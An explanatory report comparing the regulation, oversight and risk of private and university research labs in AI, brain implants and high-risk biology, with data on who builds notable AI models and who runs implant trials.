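# Private and University Research Labs in AI, Neurotechnology and Biotechnology: Comparing the Risks

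## What makes a lab private, public or unregulated

Companies, nonprofit institutes, universities and government laboratories conduct research on artificial intelligence (AI), devices that connect brains to computers, and the engineering of living organisms. These organisations follow different rules, sometimes for otherwise identical experiments. Some people conclude that privately funded, lightly regulated laboratories pose more risk than university research. Others reply that universities pose risks of their own, and that company laboratories face more law than their critics suggest.

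Sources in all three fields describe gaps in regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in October 2026 that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the systems he works on, according to The Standard's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI*. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues that for the most advanced AI, the United States has no licensing, no compulsory independent testing and no legal authority to halt an activity before it becomes too dangerous. In neurotechnology, Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports ethicists' worry that unregulated consumer wearables could give technology companies access to brain data. In biology, the United States Government's Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research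 (2026) ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. A footnote in the policy acknowledges that stopping such work at every US organisation would take further legislation.

Who does the research matters partly because much AI research has moved from universities to companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces generative AI to universities and attributes the move largely to computing power, which companies can buy and universities mostly cannot. By 2024, industry produced about nine in ten notable models. Companies have also gained influence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts more citations to Google DeepMind's general work on generative AI than to that of the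 top four academic institutions combined. If the claim about private labs is right, the riskiest AI research is now done where the fewest rules apply. Moving the work back to universities would achieve little if the claim is wrong.

### The terms

A private lab is a company or nonprofit research organisation that private parties own and mainly fund. A university lab is a research group inside a public or private university, usually with some government money. Frontier work is research that produces or extends the most advanced capability in its field at the time. A brain implant in a handful of patients can therefore qualify as easily as an AI model with millions of users, and an AI model that qualified three years ago probably does not today.

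Oversight is review by someone outside the research team who can require changes or stop the work. A company's own safety committee can provide it if the committee is separate from the team and has the power to refuse approval, though it also matters who appoints its members. Disclosure is information about the work that reaches a regulator, independent researchers or the public. An evaluator who tests a model and publishes an opinion, but cannot delay its release, provides disclosure but not oversight.

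The Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people who take part in research, applies when the research is federally funded. Whether the parallel rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apply depends on the product being tested, and some newer AI laws apply based on the developer's size. Much of the dispute about private labs is about what makes a rule apply, because two labs doing the same experiment can be subject to different rules.

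### Four questions inside one label

Scholars of public administration have spent decades analysing what "public" means. *Disentangling Blurring Boundaries*, a book chapter on the subject, replaces the single public/private divide with separate ones for legal status, regulatory power, ownership and funding, so an organisation can be public in some respects and private in others. For laboratories whose work might do harm, four questions capture most of what matters: who owns the lab, who pays for the project, who may see the results, and who can stop the work.

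Most people call a lab private because of who owns it. Ownership determines who appoints the managers and who keeps any profit, so it plausibly shapes what gets studied, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* concludes that business incentives increasingly set company research priorities, and that only academics still work on ethics and bias in language models. But it also found that 4% of corporate AI papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medicine and finance, compared with 6% of academic papers. That gap is small, although counting papers misses research that companies don't publish.

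Who pays for research often has more legal effect. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives privately funded research in private institutions as its example of work that can fall outside the Common Rule. A funder can also end a project by withdrawing its money. Between March and June 2025, the National Institutes of Health terminated more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. Federal judges later ordered the agency to reverse some of the cuts. The government has no comparable power over a lab that takes no federal money. Withdrawing funding is a blunt tool, though, and a government can use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

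Regulators may learn of a lab's work when the public does not. Under the 2026 high-risk life sciences policy, an institution with federal life-science money must report potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder each year, even if someone else paid for the work. The agency treats the report as proprietary business information where appropriate, so the public may not see it. Companies can keep results from both regulators and the public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) discusses a rule that would force technology companies to publish internal research after a set period, and raises the objection that companies might then do less of it. The objection has some force, because a company that expects to have to publish evidence of harm has a reason not to look for it.

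The power to stop work is clearest in medicine. *Institutional Review Boards* (1981), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the FDA's rules for the committees that vet research on people. An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend it after unexpected serious harm to participants. Hospital or company officials may still block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot authorize one without the board's approval.

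US federal law has no similarly orderly system for governing frontier AI, but the government has recently shown that it can halt some activity. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. The government can therefore interrupt a model's distribution by stretching a law written for another purpose, but it is unclear whether officials could have stopped the model's training or would use the same power predictably again.

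### Unregulated with respect to what

An imaginary US company tests a brain implant in patients and, in another building, alters viruses, all without federal money. The company is still regulated with respect to harm to trial participants, because the implant trial falls under the FDA's review-board rules, which define an "institution" as any public or private entity. A board must approve the trial in advance and review it at least once a year. The FDA can inspect the board's records, and can refuse to consider the trial's data if the company or the board turns its inspectors away.

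The 2026 policy only "strongly encourages" the company to copy, for its virus work, the oversight that federally funded institutions must have. A company that ignores this advice may become ineligible for federal money later, which matters little if it does not want any. Other laws may apply to particular pathogens or premises, but this policy, the one written specifically about harm to society at large, requires almost nothing of the company.

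The review board does not fill the gap, even for the implant. It weighs risks to participants against the benefits to them and the value of the knowledge. Under the FDA's rules, the board should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board could therefore examine the risk of infection around the implant closely but ignore how employers or police might eventually use a cheap device that reads intentions. This limit applies to university labs as well as private ones, because the FDA gave its boards the same approval criteria that HHS uses for the research it funds.

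Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out some years ago that many harmful uses of AI, including criminal impersonation, cyberattacks and the release of pathogens, are already crimes. AI developers may also have to pay for damage that their products cause. Most of this law applies after the harm is done. The Common Dreams piece makes the best argument against relying on it, which is that liability and insurance assume someone can pay for the damage, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI companies themselves describe. That argument is sound for catastrophes but much weaker for ordinary fraud or faulty software, for which courts regularly award damages. Calling frontier AI in the United States "unregulated" is fairly accurate if it means that developers need no prior approval to guard against very large harms, but existing laws still apply to them.

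Whether research is regulated can depend as much on its method as on its sponsor. The prohibition in the 2026 policy does not cover purely computational biology, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern takes part. This exemption also applies to a university group with a federal grant, until the group proposes to make the organism it has designed.

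### Hazard, likelihood and contribution to risk

People who call a lab risky may be referring to its hazard or its likelihood of causing harm, among other things. Hazard is the worst the work could cause, such as an epidemic or a large cyberattack. Likelihood is the chance that this happens, given the lab's precautions, staff and luck. A lab whose work could cause a disaster may be very unlikely to cause one, while a careless lab can do modest damage every month. The FDA's rules define "minimal risk" by both the probability and magnitude of harm to participants.

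A lab's contribution to risk is the amount by which its own work changes the expected harm. Suppose a project could cause a harm of size *H*, with probability *p* if the lab does the work and *q* if it abstains, allowing for everyone else who might do the same work. The lab's contribution is then (*p* − *q*) × *H*. As an invented example, suppose the chance of disaster is 2% if the lab goes ahead. If rivals would bring about a 1.5% chance anyway, the lab adds half a percentage point. If nobody else could do the work, it adds nearly the full 2 percentage points. The contribution can also be negative, when a careful lab displaces a careless one.

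AI companies argue that *q* is high when they explain why they do not slow down. According to Millennium Post's *AI Beyond Regulatory Reach?*, Anthropic's leaders cited competitive pressure and the lack of binding regulation when they loosened an earlier commitment not to advance more powerful systems without specified safety conditions. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rejects that argument. In a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. If he is right, *q* is low in the short run and each company's contribution is large.

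Sacks was arguing against new regulation, and his count of two is open to dispute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) names three men as racing hardest, the third being Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Sacks himself thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. A company that brings a dangerous capability forward by a year also adds to the risk, even if a rival would have reached it eventually, because defenders lose that year. So the fact that others would do it anyway can reduce a lab's contribution to the risk but doesn't remove it, and the size of the reduction depends on how close the others are.

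### Five hard cases

The four questions are useful where the labels "private" and "public" don't describe a lab well. The table gives typical answers for five arrangements that people call private or public with little consistency.

| Case | Who owns the lab? | Who pays? | Who may see the results? | Who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's implant tested in a university hospital | The company owns the device; a public or nonprofit body owns the hospital | Usually the company, often with help from public research facilities | The company, the investigators and the regulator; the public sees what they publish | The device regulator, the ethics committee, the hospital or the company |
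| A university project paid for by a company | The university | The company | Depends on the contract | The university or the company; a review board if people take part |
| A nonprofit institute that trains open AI models | The nonprofit | Donors, sometimes with grants | Anyone, once the models are out | Its own board, until release |
| A privately endowed university with federal grants | A private nonprofit | Federal agencies, the endowment and donors | The funder, and most readers of journals | The university, its review boards or the funder |
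| A professor's start-up | Founders and investors | Investors, sometimes with grants | Whomever the company chooses, plus the regulator of any product | Its directors; the FDA and a review board once it tests a medical product in people |

The implant case is common enough that The Embassy of Good Science's *Ethical Challenges of AI-Driven Neurotechnology Devices* treats it as a general challenge for research ethics. In the British trial of Neuralink's implant, very little besides the device is private. A public hospital hosts the study, company engineers work with the patients, and the device regulator, the national health research authorities and an ethics committee all had to approve it, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

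When a company funds research at a university, the research can have less independence but more oversight. The sponsor may influence the questions and withhold the data, but the university's rules still apply. In the United States, the 2026 policy covers even a life-science project funded entirely by a company if the university receives federal life-science money for something else. Some private funders seek this oversight. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of AI safety and ethics researchers, quotes a policy manager at a nonprofit who funds student fellowships at universities because universities can provide the ethical review that the nonprofit lacks.

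The open-model institute, by contrast, discloses about as much as a lab can and may have no oversight beyond its own board. Who can stop the work changes after release, because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it. Whether openness makes the institute safer depends on the hazard, since outsiders can find faults in a published model but can also remove its safeguards.

A university's private endowment makes rather little difference. Feeney and Welch (2012), in *Realized Publicness at Public and Private Research Universities*, describe how falling state support and the growth of technology licensing have made public universities more like private ones. In their survey of scientists at major US research universities, having federal support and ties to a federal laboratory was associated with greater research output. Whether a lab has a federal grant is usually what matters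 most for oversight, too.

A professor's start-up is hard to classify because she can work under two sets of rules in one day. If she applies for federal life-science funding, she must disclose outside support for her research, which would include money from her company. The 2026 policy requires her university to evaluate all its life-science work for dangerous gain-of-function research, but only encourages her company to do so if it takes no federal money. If she moved an experiment from the university to that company, the work would no longer have to be evaluated, even though the hazard would be the same, as would the likelihood of harm if she took her staff and equipment with her.

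The public/private distinction combines several separable features, and a lab can be private on one and public on another. *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories* (Bozeman and Crow, 1990) surveyed 966 American laboratories and concluded that the division into government, industry and university revealed little about how laboratories were organised or behaved, though it did account well for red tape. The survey is old and did not measure danger, but red tape is roughly how people in a lab experience oversight, so the sector label may still be a fair first guess at how much oversight a lab faces. It is a much poorer guide to the harm a lab's work could cause, or to whether the world would be safer if someone else did that work.

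## Where the most capable AI models are built

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies working with universities produced 5, universities on their own produced 1, and other organisations produced 2. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95, so production is concentrated in a few firms. Nonprofit labs, which are also private, appear to fall under "other", so the private share may be slightly higher than the company share.

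### What counts as notable

The label "notable" comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff choose the models by hand. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model yet trained, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance to date on a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test);
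- comparable historical significance;
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

These conditions probably bias the list towards companies. An expensive model can qualify on cost alone, even if it breaks no record. The obvious way for a university group with little money and few users to qualify is through citations, but a new model has not had time to collect 5,000. The threshold was previously 1,000 citations in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, and Epoch AI still gives that figure on its main database page.

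The citation rule may also exaggerate the trend. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put industry's share of notable models at 60% for 2023 and nearly 90% for 2024. Companies did pull ahead, but academic models from 2023 had also had an extra year to attract citations.

Stanford HAI warns that the list is incomplete. Epoch's coverage is best for language and vision models and probably worse for specialised ones such as audio generators. Its staff add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add less prominent ones, so the totals change. The report's PDF, which uses data from 12 February 2026, lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025. The accompanying web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists 59 and 35, presumably from a different snapshot.

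That discrepancy of 14 models is large for a list of 95, but even if all 14 came from universities, companies would still have built 87 of 109, or about 80%. Epoch also has a stricter category of "frontier" models, which ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released. Stanford HAI finds that companies lead by that measure too.

### Why universities still write most of the papers

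Universities publish far more AI research than companies do. According to Stanford HAI, academia wrote 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. Industry's share was higher in the United States, at about a quarter. But the number of industry papers among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

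The count of six understates companies' involvement because Stanford HAI puts papers written jointly by companies and universities in a separate category. Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 papers for 2024. The ranking for a recent year also shifts as citations accumulate. Even so, a highly cited paper is much more likely to come from a university alone than from a company alone.

Academics can publish most papers on AI models while companies build the most capable ones, because a typical AI paper costs far less than a leading model. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other systems build on. Of these papers, 4,851 had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from a company. The median accepted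 paper used four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, but companies train the largest models on many thousands.

Most of these papers start from a model that already exists. Only 13.3% dealt with pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Another 36.1% dealt with adapting a model afterwards, and 48.7% with how a finished model runs. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. If ten university groups each wrote a paper about Llama, academia would gain ten publications, but Llama would still count as Meta's notable model.

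Companies may also be publishing less of what they know. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. After leaving academia for good, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Companies tend to publish more about safety than about the abilities of their best models, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

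It is unclear how much of the fall in top-cited papers, from 19 to 6, is due to secrecy. Industry's share of AI papers in the Census-linked data rose from 27% to 32% over roughly two decades because companies employed a growing share of the researchers. Those data end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and competition between the companies increased. If secrecy explains most of the drop, companies became more secretive only recently. Either way, citation counts are a poor guide to where the most capable systems are.

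### What it costs to build a leading model

The main reason it is companies that build these models is the enormous fixed cost. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists specialised chips and memory, networking, data centres, electricity, cooling, engineers and repeated experiments. A developer pays for most of this before it has anything to sell. The advantage then grows, because better models bring in customers, whose payments finance the next round of machines.

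The cost of training also rises quickly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, or grows roughly fivefold each year. It cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Shared public machines help some of these researchers but don't provide enough computing to train a leading model.

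University research money is also unevenly distributed. In the survey of US computing departments that Allen and Taufer use, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while departments near the bottom saw almost no growth. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). That averages $95 billion each, or about 2,000 times the research spending of the 90th-percentile department. The ratio overstates the gap in research, since much of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers. But the companies can use part of these data centres for experiments at short notice, which gives them an advantage over universities that have no data centre.

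Failed experiments are a large part of the cost, and published figures tend to leave them out. Hao and colleagues asked authors how many GPUs they had used. For 46% of the papers where a comparison was possible, the answer was higher than the published number, often because the paper left out some of the team's experiments. The median of four is therefore probably somewhat low. A company that can afford ten attempts at a large model also learns things that a university with only one attempt does not.

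Technology companies also have an advantage in data and engineering. They collect data from billions of users in the ordinary course of business, and they can employ large teams of software engineers to keep thousands of chips working together. Doctoral students cannot easily do that work alongside their research.

The gap was already wide before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured it in a 2023 article in the journal Science, whose results Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* sets out:

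| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs whom industry hired | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |

They also found that in 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Industry's share of conference papers grew much more slowly than its share of the largest models, so the gap between the two is not new.

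Marciniak cites Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) for the finding that unequal access to computing threatens both what academics can contribute and their ability to check companies' work independently. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that academic labs working alone built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and under 10% in the 2020s. The article does not name its source for these figures.

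Scientists who use AI models but don't build them have also fallen behind. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the models that developers built with those that scientists adopted in their papers. In 2015 the average adopted model was 5.4 times larger than the average new one, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger. The gap exists partly because many scientific tasks don't need a huge model, but cost and technical difficulty are likely reasons too.

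### Researchers have moved as well

Companies employed 48% of US AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Pay is an obvious cause. Between 2001 and 2021, annual pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The increase in moves to industry came mainly from young researchers joining companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. Microsoft fits that description better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which were small or did not exist for most of the period.

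Later evidence is patchier but suggests that the movement has continued. The Atlantic identified more than 80 current or former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and TuttoTech reports that observers think this is an undercount. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, summarises reporting by The Information on departures in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects most colleagues on such leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students who have little equipment.

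Eighty professors is a small share of the tens of thousands of people in the field. The loss matters more if companies take the strongest researchers, and there is some evidence that they do. Schneier on Security's *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026) describes a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were an estimated 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups were chosen to contrast sharply, so the typical difference must be much smaller.

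An exodus may not explain the shortage of AI professors. An older study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed the shortage to slow university hiring, Inside Higher Ed reported. According to the study, AI experts were still interested in academic careers, but universities had not created posts fast enough to meet student demand. Department chairs interviewed by Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether an exodus was the cause. More posts would probably help with teaching, but they would not give the new professors the computing power to train a leading model.

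### What universities still contribute

Universities developed some of the AI industry's fundamental methods. In 2012, University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students entered their model AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google bought their three-person company, which had no product, in March 2013, according to 이's South Korean newspaper article *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. Companies have also developed fundamental methods. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

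*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that universities are better suited to evaluating AI models than to competing to build the largest one. Academics can check claims, document where data came from and test whether results hold up, and they have less to gain from a favourable answer. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial bias. They needed access to the products but did not have to build a competing system. When a company withholds its training code or a model's size, however, outsiders may find a fault but be unable to work out its cause.

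Universities can also do much security research, such as finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards and testing whether a model leaks private data. The security papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed had a lower median GPU count than other papers, though the difference was not statistically significant. But some safety work needs a frontier model. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she wanted the data, computing and budget she considered necessary for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿.

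Universities also help to produce small open models, which outsiders can download, inspect and modify. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded example. Open models matter to other scientists, making up 78% of the models that researchers adopted from 2019 onwards, according to Trišović and colleagues. Stanford HAI singles out Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a private nonprofit. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford HAI calls its results comparable on several benchmarks. That description is generous for at least one of them, a 2025 mathematics competition on which Stanford HAI shows an Olmo 3 model scoring 78.1% and the other models in the comparison scoring between 91% and 96%.

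The value of these contributions does not depend entirely on computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Hao et al., 2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences and found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, though the link was stronger for total computing power. A small team can still write an influential paper, but the study does not show that such a team could build a model with similar influence.

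### Should cheaper capability count as frontier?

Some of the most consequential university research may never produce a notable model. A group might, for example, discover how to train last year's best model for a tenth of the price. The resulting model would use too little computing to meet Epoch's definition of a frontier model. Epoch's staff could still include it in their broader list of notable models because of its unusually good performance for its cost. If the group published only the method, its work would not appear on either list.

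There is a good argument for counting such work as frontier research, because companies can adopt the method too and spend what they save on a larger model than they could otherwise have afforded. The discovery then extends what the most capable models can do, even though the researchers who made it trained no large model, and it would be odd to credit the whole advance to the company that paid for the final training run.

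Almost any improvement in machine learning makes something cheaper. If every such improvement counted as frontier work, "frontier" would cover most of the field, and we would learn very little from comparing frontier labs with others. A reasonable compromise is to count only discoveries that make possible something nobody could do before, rather than those that only let more people do what a few already could. The difference may become clear only years later, as it did with the transformer.

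Low-cost replication of AI models can still be risky, even if it isn't counted as frontier work. A capability in three companies' data centres is easier to control than the same capability on thousands of private computers, and a lab's contribution to risk includes what its discoveries let other people do. The 2025 count of 87 models to 1 is good evidence about where the most capable AI models are built, but it doesn't measure relative risk, because it leaves out the methods that universities publish for anyone to use.

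## Where brain implants and high-risk biology are developed

Frontier work on brain implants and dangerous pathogens has not moved to companies as completely as frontier AI has. University teams achieved most of the published firsts in using implants to restore speech and movement, but companies are now implanting devices in people faster than universities are and taking those devices to market. Governments and universities run nearly all the highest-containment pathogen laboratories in the United States, but companies make much of the synthetic DNA that biologists use.

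### How a brain implant works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain signals into commands for a computer or machine. It has four parts: electrodes, a computer, a device to control and some form of feedback (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*). When a paralysed man tries to move his hand, electrodes inside his skull pick up activity from the brain region that would normally control it. The computer digitises the signal, and software trained on his earlier attempts estimates which movement he intended. A cursor or robotic arm then moves. He sees the result and adjusts his next attempt. In a few systems, extra electrodes stimulate the brain to produce a sense of touch.

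Designers must choose how close to brain cells to place the electrodes. The most common implant is a version of the Utah array from Blackrock Neurotech. Its 96 electrodes penetrate the upper layers of the brain and can detect individual cells firing. The signal becomes unusable within three years in some people but lasts four years or longer in others. Sheets of electrodes that lie on the brain's surface record only groups of cells, but the tissue reacts less to them. Synchron, a New York company, avoids opening the skull by passing its device through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the brain. That device has only 16 electrodes, and Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found no procedure for removing it.

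### How many people have one

Patrick-Krueger and colleagues looked for everyone who received a long-term implant between 1998 and the end of 2023 to restore communication, movement or touch. They found 67 people across 21 research groups. Only 16 of those people, in four groups, received their implants before 2014. Large public research programmes in the United States and the European Union then expanded the field, and the number of groups more than quadrupled.

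Synchron is the only company among the 21 groups, with 10 of the 67 participants. The true company share may be a little higher. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues list four participants under the Georgia Institute of Technology, but *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) attributes that team's papers to a company, Neural Signals. Four more people took part at nonprofit institutes, one of which worked with a university. Even if these eight participants all count as private, universities and public hospitals account for 49 of the 67, or nearly three-quarters. The largest group, BrainGate, is a consortium of universities and hospitals that includes Brown, Stanford and Massachusetts General Hospital. It implanted devices in 16 people between 2004 and 2023.

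Dohle and colleagues found 80 participants by searching up to December 2024, a year later than the other review. The 13 extra people reflect the teams' different counting rules as well as the extra year. Dohle and colleagues counted people whose implant decoded an intention to move or speak and used it to control something outside the body. They found 57 of the 80 in published studies and the other 23 in sources such as conference talks, press releases, company blogs and emails. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues also used press releases and correspondence, but they left out two people they knew of, one who died of disease and one whose device failed. Such exclusions may suit a study of how long people use implants, but a count of people exposed to the risk should include both.

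Broader definitions produce much larger numbers. A 2026 review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, compares the count of 67 with a count of 214 patients that used different eligibility rules. In *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*, Swetlitz, Rai and Tong put the number of recipients in the hundreds. For long-term implants that restore movement or speech, a total somewhat above 100 seems likely by late 2026, mostly because of Neuralink.

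### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had permission for a trial at the end of 2023 but no known participants. It implanted its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, in 2024. By January 2026 it had 21, up from 12, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients*. In November the company put the number at more than 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). In under three years, Neuralink had implanted nearly twice as many people as BrainGate had in two decades. These are the company's own figures, and there is no public register of participants to check them against.

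Surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London operated on all seven of Neuralink's participants in Britain between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre. Synchron took more than four years to reach ten participants. The British study, GB-PRIME, is an early feasibility study, a small first trial held before a device's design is final. It tests the safety and function of an implant with more than 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair, which a robot places in the brain. The chief investigator is a surgeon at the public hospital with an honorary post at University College London. Neuralink's rapid growth therefore relies partly on public hospitals and their staff.

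On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a larger trial meant to provide the evidence for marketing approval. The company calls it the first such trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. It will enrol people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Researchers will study how well participants can operate digital devices by thought, and whether the implant remains safe and reliable. Earlier participants took part in feasibility studies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Mynet's *FDA'dan Neuralink'e onay çıktı! Düşünceyle cihaz kontrolünde önemli adım*, a Turkish account of the company's statement.

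The FDA's permission covers the trial, not the sale of the implant. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to marketing approval. Neuralink's announcement did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, so it is too early to judge how much evidence the trial could provide.

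### University results and company products

University teams reached most of the early milestones. A participant in the Georgia Tech study, which began in 1998, was the first person to control a cursor with a long-term implant. BrainGate's first participant, implanted in 2004, moved a cursor in two dimensions and opened and closed a prosthetic hand. A team at the University of Pittsburgh produced sensations of touch by stimulating the brain. Researchers in Lausanne connected a brain implant to a stimulator on the spinal cord, which let a man with a partial spinal injury stand and walk. Some of his improvement persisted when the stimulator was off.

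Universities also lead in published results on speech. Before 2021, people using the best systems typed by moving a cursor around an on-screen keyboard. BrainGate researchers roughly tripled the speed by decoding attempted handwriting instead. In 2023, two teams reached much higher speeds by decoding attempted speech. BrainGate's system reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and a system from the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 with a vocabulary of 1,024. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. BrainGate's slower result is arguably more impressive, since choosing among 125,000 words is harder.

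The UCSF team has since decoded words and gestures together, according to Hindustan Times' *A new device lets severely paralysed patients communicate more effectively*. Two paralysed people controlled an avatar with about two-thirds accuracy, although each could use only about ten words and phrases and about as many gestures.

Companies often present themselves as turning laboratory demonstrations into products people can use every day. Michael Mager, chief executive of the implant company Precision Neuroscience, told Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025) that it was "time to turn this academic work into a thriving industry". University researchers have also gone well beyond a laboratory demonstration with at least one participant. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS in the BrainGate trial who received four arrays in 2023.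 He had previously communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters. By June 2026 he had spoken nearly 2 million words through the implant, according to *ALS patient communicates independently thanks to brain implant* (Hoefnagel, 2026). This is a single case, and the device may not work as well for others.

Companies' clearest contributions are in hardware and surgery. Penetrating arrays in university studies have usually needed a cable through the skin, which is awkward for daily life. Dohle and colleagues knew of no published study of a fully implanted penetrating array, though Neuralink had reported on its blog that two people were using one independently at home. A team in Utrecht published results from a fully implanted system in 2016, but it used surface electrodes and adapted hardware from the company Medtronic. Neuralink's surgical robot and Synchron's method of reaching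 the brain through a vein are also company advances, though Dohle and colleagues list Synchron's research under the University of Melbourne as well.

The table compares Neuralink with BrainGate and four other companies.

| Programme | Who runs it | Where the electrodes go | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | Universities and hospitals | Into the brain | Long-running trial; 16 participants by the end of 2023 |
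| Neuralink | Company | Into the brain | More than 30 participants; US pivotal trial authorised in November 2026 |
| Synchron | Company | Inside a vein beside the brain | 10 participants as of 2025; pivotal trial in preparation |
| Paradromics | Company | Into the brain | First long-term trial began in 2025 |
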